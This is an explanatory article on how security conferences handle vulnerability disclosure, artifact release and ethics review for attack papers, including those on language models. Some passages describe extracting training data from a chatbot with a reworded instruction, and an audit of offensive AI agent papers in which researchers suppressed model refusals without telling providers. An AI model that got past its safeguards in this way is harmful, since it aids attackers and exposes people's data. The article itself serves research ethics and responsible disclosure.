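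For 2026, USENIX accepted three main reasons for withholding an artifact: a license that forbids sharing, the risk that attackers would use a method before anyone had deployed defenses, and harm to the people studied. If the reviewers disagreed with the reason, the authors had to hand over the material or lose their place in the program, according to USENIX's call for artifacts. An exception covered only the item it was granted for, so a team withholding a dangerous prompt still had to publish its harmless analysis code.

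USENIX recommended storing sensitive artifacts on a platform such as Zenodo, a public research archive that lets authors approve each request for access. Everything else had to go in a separate public collection. Authors who used restricted access for harmless files could have their acceptance withdrawn.

For 2027, USENIX distinguishes more clearly between showing artifacts to reviewers and publishing them. It wants authors to submit even artifacts they will never make public, and to mark them as such. Authors may withhold artifacts from reviewers only because of a legal obstacle, such as a nondisclosure agreement, or a similar problem. The ethics appendix is now optional, but the open science appendix is still compulsory. A team that withholds its prompts because of possible misuse therefore still has to explain part of its ethical reasoning in the open science appendix.

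ACM CCS has similar exceptions and lists disclosure concerns as a separate one. It encourages authors who cannot share everything to provide partial, synthetic or redacted artifacts. For the extraction paper, the team could write passages about invented people in the same format as the real passages, so that reviewers can run the matching program. Reviewers may decide that they cannot evaluate a central claim if it depends on something the authors withhold without a convincing reason.

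Artifacts shared with reviewers can be leaked or misused, even though both conferences require confidentiality and CCS can remove and ban committee members who misuse them. Authors normally provide a link in the paper, and neither conference lets them track who opens it. Whoever stole papers in the CCS breach of January 2026 probably got the links too, and the authors would not have seen the downloads. A team with a working attack on a product that has not been fixed should ask the chairs for a safer way to share the attack.

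### Four ways to release an attack

Authors can decide separately whether to release each part of a project. A jailbreak paper, for example, may include a search program, the prompts it found, the model's answers and a script that calculates the success rate. The script is harmless, but the prompts may work on a product people use today.

| Option | What other researchers can check | What an attacker gets | When it fits |
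|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Everything, while the tested model is available | A working attack | The flaw is repaired, or the material is harmless |
| Redaction | The method and totals, but not every example | The general method | Personal details and dangerous answers |
| Access on request | Everything, if the authors approve | A working attack if someone leaks it | Prompts that still work, with no complete repair in sight |
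| Release after a fix | Little at first, everything later | Little until the release date | A vendor is making progress on a repair |

Full release is the best option for science. Other vendors can run the program on their own models, and people who build defenses can test them against the real attack instead of a weaker imitation. Independent checks also correct mistakes, as Deng and colleagues did for prompt stealing, and are much easier when the original authors share their code. The case for full release is stronger for hosted models, because once a company withdraws one, the saved answers may be the only evidence that an attack worked.

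Withholding material also protects less than authors may hope, because a paper has to explain its method well enough to persuade reviewers, and a skilled attacker can often rebuild the attack from that explanation.

The main argument for withholding is that many attackers lack the skill to write the code or don't want to spend a week on it, and a ready-made program removes that obstacle. Release is also permanent, while a team that withholds something can publish it later. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* redacted names that had appeared in its early versions, but this could not make them secret again, so authors should decide what to release before they post a first preprint.

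The extraction team could redact each passage by replacing it with a cryptographic hash, so that a writer who has the original page can check for a match while other readers see only a meaningless code. This works for long passages but not for a phone number on its own, because a computer can quickly hash every ten-digit number and see which one matches.

Access on request keeps the evidence available, but it lets the authors decide who can check their work. They could ignore a rival who doubts their results, or leave the university and stop answering. They can reduce both problems by publishing the conditions for access and naming a second person who can approve requests, though one careless recipient can still make everything public.

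Waiting for a fix before release suits ordinary software better than jailbreaks or open-weight models, where a fix might never come. Authors who withhold material should set a date to review that decision, even if they expect to withhold it again.

On balance, the possibility of misuse justifies withholding working inputs while they still threaten people and withholding strangers' personal details permanently, but it rarely justifies withholding anything else. The extraction team could publish its matching program, the masked passages and the hashes with the paper, and restrict access to the reworded instruction until the vendor blocks it or a year has passed. If the instruction still works after a year, the team should ask who would be at risk before releasing it. The 31 people's details should not appear in any version.

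## How committees check disclosure and when they reject papers

Technical reviewers are usually the first to question a paper's ethics section. At IEEE S&P, USENIX Security and NDSS, a reviewer with doubts can refer the paper to a research ethics committee, while at ACM CCS the track chairs handle these concerns. Conferences rarely explain individual decisions publicly, so most of the evidence comes from chairs' figures and three studies of how researchers handle ethics.

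### From a reviewer's flag to a decision

Ethics committee chairs described the usual procedure to Hantke and colleagues. A reviewer flags the paper in the review form. One or two members of the committee then read it, assess how the authors handled the problem, and send them questions through HotCRP. After the authors answer, the committee makes a recommendation. It has no formal power to reject a paper, and the program chairs make the final decision.

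Suppose the four researchers who extracted training data from a chatbot submit their paper to IEEE S&P with the weak version of their ethics section. A reviewer flags the paper because the section mentions "responsible disclosure" without giving a recipient or a date. A member of the ethics committee asks when the team told the vendor, how the vendor responded, and what will happen to the contact details of the 31 people.

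The researchers answer that they reported the flaw two days after finding it and that the vendor blocked the instruction about seven weeks later. They also promise to mask the contact details. The ethics committee can now advise the chairs that ethics is no obstacle, and the researchers can add these facts to the final version.

If the researchers had told nobody, they could still write to the vendor that day. This would meet the IEEE S&P notification deadline if the rebuttal period had not ended, but they would also have to justify the delay. Hantke's interviewees thought that authors can often resolve missing disclosure during the rebuttal, whereas nobody can undo the mistreatment of a study participant. Late disclosure is only a partial remedy, because it may still lead to a fix but doesn't help anyone an attacker harmed in the meantime.

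The committee usually has to take the authors' word for what they did. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues interviewed 24 security researchers, including reviewers and ethics committee members, for *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025). One said, "I don't think you can determine if the research was done ethically." This person thought a reviewer can only tell whether the authors addressed the ethical issues in writing.

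A committee could ask the vendor whether the attack was disclosed, but this could reveal a confidential submission. Authors can help by offering a redacted copy of the vendor's reply. Two senior researchers told Hantke's group that attaching review board documents to a submission might avoid questions later, and the same is probably true of vendor letters.

### Papers that nobody flags

An ethics committee normally sees only the papers that reviewers flag. Some of Hantke's interviewees worried that reviewers who focus on technical matters would overlook ethical problems, and one suggested that the committee also check a random sample of the other papers. Jailbreak papers are especially easy to miss because a reviewer who doesn't consider a jailbreak a vulnerability has no reason to ask whether the authors reported it.

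Hantke's group asked interviewees to rate possible review form items on a five-point scale. A written explanation for the ethics committee averaged 4.55, and a numerical ethics score averaged 2.55. With an explanation such as "the authors never say whether they contacted the vendor", the committee knows what to ask, whereas a low score shows only that something is wrong.

Committee members also need the right knowledge. One of Sri Ramulu's interviewees complained that ethics committee members don't always understand the research they assess. USENIX Security added philosophers to its committee in 2025 and paired them with technical members. Two of Hantke's interviewees mentioned this pairing, which reportedly helped the philosophers and technical members understand each other.

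By the time an ethics committee reads a paper, the experiments are over. Three junior researchers in Hantke's study wanted to consult a committee earlier, but at least four senior ones thought this would take too much work. Organizers closed a previous service for early questions because few people used it. Authors who most need this advice may be the least likely to ask for it, since they may not realize their project raises an ethical question.

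### Track chairs at ACM CCS

If the extraction team submitted to ACM CCS instead, a reviewer in the machine learning track could raise the same doubt. The track chairs would then have to get answers from the team and decide what to do without advice from a central ethics committee. Hantke and colleagues saw no sign that CCS planned to create one for 2026.

This arrangement saves a step, but the same people judge the science and the ethics, so enthusiasm for a result may affect how closely they examine the authors' conduct. The reviewers of the hypocrite commits paper rated it very highly and missed its main ethical problem. If a reviewer flags a paper, a separate committee with less interest in the result may notice such a problem.

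### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

Researchers may say that a paper "had ethics problems" to describe quite different decisions. A desk rejection for a missing ethics section concerns the manuscript, not the authors' conduct. USENIX Security '26 could have rejected the extraction team's paper for leaving out the appendix even if the team had notified the vendor within two days. The same check could have passed a paper that included the appendix but came from a team that had notified nobody.

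Committees reject a paper for an undisclosed flaw after reviewers have read it and judged that the authors should have told the vendor and had no good reason for waiting. Most of Hantke's interviewees considered rejection on ethical grounds essential but wanted it to be a last resort, after the authors have had a chance to answer. One former program chair argued that without any rejections, people willing to act unethically would have no incentive to change.

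Rejecting a paper doesn't protect the people who use the affected model, because the authors can submit the paper elsewhere without telling the vendor about the flaw. A committee that rejects a paper for lack of disclosure should therefore also urge the authors to notify the vendor.

Sometimes a committee accepts a paper but publishes ethical concerns alongside it. Hantke and colleagues cite two papers that carried such a statement on the first page. *Encore*, published at the networking conference SIGCOMM in 2015, measured web censorship in a way that raised fears for users in repressive countries. *Tales of Favicons and Caches* (NDSS 2021) was about tracking people through their browsers.

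Researchers disagree about such statements. One former chair told Hantke's group that a statement warns others not to do similar work. Another said it stigmatizes the paper, and a third researcher thought publication sets a bad precedent regardless of the statement. Authors may also post a preprint without the statement, so many readers never see it.

Sri Ramulu's interviewees also disagreed. One wanted to reject any paper with serious ethical concerns immediately. Another thought rejection was pointless because the research had already happened, and a third wanted such papers published as lessons. They agreed more that papers should not be published if publication itself would cause harm, for instance by revealing confidential information.

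If a team overloaded a chatbot during its experiments, the harm is over, and a statement can explain what the team did wrong. If the vendor doesn't know about the attack, publication itself creates much of the danger, and a statement on the first page won't stop anyone from using the method. The committee should then delay or reject the attack paper.

IEEE S&P publishes a review with every accepted paper, so a published review doesn't suggest misconduct, even if it lists some remaining concerns.

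### How many papers the chairs reject without review

The USENIX Security '25 program chairs administratively rejected 350 of 2,385 submissions for breaking the submission policies, 245 in the first cycle and 105 in the second. *An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security* (Doupé, 2025) quotes the chairs' message reporting these figures. Hantke and colleagues put the first-cycle rate at over 20% and identified missing ethics sections as the main cause.

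The 350 rejections cover every kind of policy violation, and neither source gives a separate count for ethics sections. If "main cause" means more than half, at least 123 papers in the first cycle were rejected over their ethics sections.

Based on the same figures, the rate fell between the cycles. If 245 papers were more than 20% of the first cycle's submissions, that cycle had fewer than 1,225 submissions. The second cycle then had more than 1,160, so its 105 rejections were at most about 9% of submissions.

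For comparison, *NDSS'25 Statistics* (Okhravi and Pöpper, 2025) lists 58 desk rejections in addition to 1,311 valid submissions. The totals in the table include the desk rejections.

| Conference and cycle | Submissions | Rejected without full review | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security '25, first cycle | Fewer than 1,225 (calculated) | 245 | More than 20% |
| USENIX Security '25, second cycle | More than 1,160 (calculated) | 105 | At most about 9% |
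| USENIX Security '25, total | 2,385 | 350 | 14.7% |
| NDSS 2025, summer | 374 | 9 | 2.4% |
| NDSS 2025, fall | 995 | 49 | 4.9% |
| NDSS 2025, total | 1,369 | 58 | 4.2% |

The drop at USENIX most likely happened because authors had heard about the new rule by the second cycle, so more of them included the section, though they may not have notified vendors more often. The lower rate at NDSS fits this explanation, because Hantke's group found that only USENIX had made the section mandatory for all papers by then. But the two conferences also differ in other rules, and Okhravi and Pöpper give no reasons for the NDSS rejections.

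None of these numbers shows how often a conference rejects a paper because of an undisclosed flaw. Those rejections follow a full review, so they are counted in the much larger total of ordinary rejections. The 350 papers are therefore not evidence that USENIX enforces vendor notification.

The chairs of the 2026 symposium wrote a "between-cycle transparency report" about how they run the process and make decisions. USENIX linked to it from the second cycle's submission site, and it is the natural place to look for newer figures. For 2027, papers are no longer desk-rejected for a missing ethics appendix, so any drop in desk rejections could simply reflect the rule change.

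### No public case of a machine learning paper

Neither the chairs' figures nor the three studies identify a machine learning paper that one of the four conferences rejected because its authors had not notified the vendor. This is weak evidence about how often such rejections happen, because committee members and authors have good reasons to keep quiet. In a statement about allegations concerning its peer review, USENIX called it unacceptable for committee members to share confidential details and warned that doing so could harm or intimidate people. Authors also have little reason to announce that their papers were rejected on ethical grounds.

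Even a rejected paper's authors may not know how much its disclosure affected the decision. A reviewer for IEEE S&P 2026 who blogs as mohannadcse wrote in *Reviewing at S&P 2026* that a paper needs a scientific framing as well as a previously unknown vulnerability to be accepted. The committee made an exception for one paper that read somewhat like a technical report, because its vulnerabilities were so serious. An attack paper with poor disclosure could easily have a weak framing too, and reviewers could reject it without deciding which problem was worse.

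Doupé also described a study in which he and his colleagues interviewed 21 committee members, 12 of whom had chaired a program committee. One member said that low acceptance rates can lead reviewers to look for reasons to reject a paper. A vague sentence about disclosure may give them a reason to reject a borderline paper.

Okhravi and Pöpper found that the security of AI and machine learning was the most common topic among both accepted and rejected papers at NDSS 2025. This mainly reflects how many such papers are submitted, so it does little to explain why committees reject them.

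IEEE S&P has published reviews with its accepted papers since 2024. These reviews don't cover rejected papers, but they could show where a committee accepted an attack on a model despite doubts about the disclosure. None of the three studies reports how often this happens. Somebody could count the cases by reading the reviews of all accepted attack papers on commercial models. The count could still miss papers whose authors resolved the problem during the rebuttal, because the published reviews may not mention it.

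Hantke's group proposed publishing a separate summary of each ethics discussion. Junior interviewees rated the idea 4.10 out of 5, and senior ones 3.70. Supporters thought authors can't learn from a discussion they never see. One skeptic said most discussions only establish whether the authors addressed an issue, so readers would learn little. Another pointed out that researchers sometimes knowingly break a law in a minor way and may not want a written record of it. Teams that have violated a vendor's terms of service might have a similar worry.

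Hantke and colleagues also suggest publishing rejection decisions without names, which would avoid some of these problems. Authors could see, for example, that a committee had rejected a jailbreak paper whose authors waited six months to write to the vendor. The published decision would have to leave out the model and the technique, or it could reveal a flaw that still needs fixing.

### Disclosure in 1,154 published papers

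Sri Ramulu's team examined every paper it could collect from the four conferences' 2024 proceedings. Three researchers read the first 30 papers together to agree on how to classify them. Two of them then classified papers independently and met after every 30 to resolve differences. After 460 papers, one person classified each remaining paper, and the lead author checked a random 10% of the total.

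They found that 257 papers, or 22%, mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities. Most used the older term "responsible disclosure". Some had a separate section detailing what the authors had done. But 839 papers, or 73%, did not discuss ethics at all.

Most of those 839 papers offered theory, proofs, better system designs or methods for finding flaws, and did not report specific vulnerabilities. The team didn't count how many of the 1,154 papers contained a flaw that someone should have reported, so readers can't tell from the figure of 257 what share of authors met their obligations. That figure also leaves out every rejected paper.

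The interviews help explain why published papers contain so little discussion of ethics. In conversations averaging 48 minutes, the 24 researchers often described long discussions with colleagues about possible harm, and several had abandoned projects for ethical reasons. Little of this reached their papers, partly because researchers don't publish papers about experiments they decided not to run. Sri Ramulu and colleagues suggest that authors also lacked the space and incentives to write about it.

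Most interviewees weighed harm against benefit, and many relied on instinct and experience to do it. They had agreed to an interview about ethics, so they probably cared about the subject more than the average researcher. Tadayoshi Kohno, a member of the research team, had a chairing role on the USENIX Security ethics committees in 2025 and 2026. This gave the team unusual knowledge of the process but also a stake in how people see it.

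### When one conference rejects a paper and another accepts it

Sri Ramulu's interviewees described how reviewers with different assumptions can disagree. One complained that some colleagues who insist ethics is clear-cut may call it unethical to attack an American company's firewall but ethical to breach China's national firewall.

Another interviewee said that an American reviewer had misjudged a study by assuming that the students in it shared rooms, which they didn't at that university.

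Hantke's group analyzed the 99 calls for papers, along with 37 review forms going back to 2019, and interviewed ten senior and ten junior researchers between April 2025 and January 2026. One interviewee had seen one of the four conferences reject a paper on ethical grounds and another of the four accept it.

Hantke and colleagues don't name the paper or describe the problem, and its authors may have improved it between submissions. We also can't tell from one recollection how common such cases are. The account is believable, though, because the conferences have different rules and their reviewers often disagree about ethics.

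Interviewees rated the idea of a single ethics committee for all four conferences 4.00 out of 5, but the researchers had told them to ignore practical difficulties, which probably raised the score. The conferences have different organizers and tight schedules, and someone would have to pay for the committee and take responsibility for its decisions. Some interviewees preferred a joint body that would set common principles and leave individual cases to each conference.

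Two interviewees weren't worried that authors could take a rejected paper to a less prestigious venue, because it would have "basically no impact" there. That may be true of its effect on an academic career, but an attacker can use a working method wherever it is published.

### Offensive AI agents

The third study covered a narrower group of papers, those on offensive AI agents. In these programs, a language model chooses and carries out the steps of a cyberattack, such as finding a weak server and breaking into it. Researchers build them to test defenses, but criminals could use them too.

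In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) examined 54 papers that presented such agents. They found 35 through the research database Scopus and 19 by following citations of two early papers. They scored each paper on eleven points drawn from *The Menlo Report* and security conferences' 2026 rules. Happe scored the papers and discussed difficult cases with Cito. They also reviewed every case in which either of two language models gave a different score.

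| What the papers reported | Number of papers out of 54 |
|---|---|
| Measures to protect the experiment or its immediate target | 49 |
| The possibility of misuse | 31 |
| A concrete countermeasure against misuse | 8 |
| Bypassing a model's safeguards | 9 |
| Telling the model's provider about such a bypass | 0 |
| Telling a provider about dangerous capabilities, with no bypass reported | 3 |

In the nine papers, researchers had to get past a model's refusals before it would help with an attack. They were in effect using a jailbreak as a tool and may not have thought of it as a finding, which would explain why they didn't report it. Only one paper in the collection described a new vulnerability in ordinary software, and the researchers did report that one to the vendor.

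Happe and Cito traced the practice of suppressing refusals to the two early papers, one of them their own. The other, *PentestGPT*, appeared at USENIX Security in 2024. According to Sri Ramulu and colleagues, USENIX's call for papers that year already mentioned vulnerability disclosure. Reviewers of such a paper focus on how well the agent attacks its targets, so they can easily overlook the safeguard the authors defeated in the process.

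The audit can't show how well the four conferences enforce their rules, because most of the papers were older than the 2026 rules and many were preprints or came from other venues. Some authors may also have contacted a provider without mentioning it. Even so, reviewers looking for unreported jailbreaks should check the methods section as well as the results.

Happe and Cito also tested whether authors who recognized the risk of misuse did more about it. Of the authors who recognized it, 52% gave at least general advice to defenders, compared with 9% of the others. Even among those who recognized the risk, only 23% offered concrete countermeasures, compared with 4% of the others, and that difference could be due to chance in such a small sample.

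### The dispute over mandatory ethics sections

In 2025, USENIX required every paper to have an ethics section because, as it explained in its submission policies, reviewers had to evaluate the ethics of every submission. It also argued that ethics should play a role in every paper at a conference about practical applications.

Supporters say that writing the section makes authors reflect. One of Hantke's interviewees gave ethics more thought for the 2025 symposium than for any other venue, and has built on that experience in later papers. The section can also clear up misunderstandings before a reviewer raises them, and gives newcomers examples to learn from.

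Opponents doubt that people reflect when they write only to avoid a desk rejection. The clearest evidence is the junior researchers who copied phrases or used a language model. One senior interviewee compared the rule to strict password policies, which lead people to reuse passwords and can make accounts less secure. Another thought the copying was a temporary problem that reviewers could correct in their comments.

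One of Sri Ramulu's interviewees objected that if every paper has a standard paragraph about ethics, readers stop paying attention to such paragraphs, including the ones that matter. Two people in Hantke's study questioned whether the effort was justified, since few submissions had raised serious ethical concerns in the past.

Both sides can be right because they are describing different authors. An author who has never thought about vendor notification may learn something from having to write about it. One who has already decided that ethics is irrelevant can write an acceptable paragraph in a minute, especially with a language model, and it can sound responsible without including any facts about what the authors did.

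Specific questions are harder to evade. A form could ask when the authors found the flaw, when they told the vendor, and how the vendor responded. Authors could lie, but few would want to invent a date that a vendor could later contradict. Several of Hantke's interviewees favored a checklist like the one the machine learning conference NeurIPS uses, with some room for free text.

Hantke and colleagues recommend keeping the section mandatory, with clearly defined exceptions. Authors would answer four questions about who has a stake in the work, how it affects them, what the authors did to reduce harm, and why they went ahead. Those with nothing to discuss, such as a theorist, could then certify that they qualify for an exemption. They would still have to consider the subject, but wouldn't have to write about it at length.

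USENIX made the appendix optional for 2027, which removed the desk rejections that authors disliked most and probably some of the copied text. But reviewers now have to notice and ask about any ethical problem that authors overlook.

There is little evidence on which approach works better. Sri Ramulu's team studied papers from the year before the requirement began. Hantke's group left 2025 out of its keyword search because authors no longer had a choice, so neither study could compare what authors did with and without the rule. One senior researcher told Hantke's group that conferences "conduct a little too many experiments without evaluating them".

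The chairs could evaluate this one at the 2027 symposium by counting how many attack-paper authors include the appendix voluntarily and how often reviewers have to ask the others whether they told the vendor.
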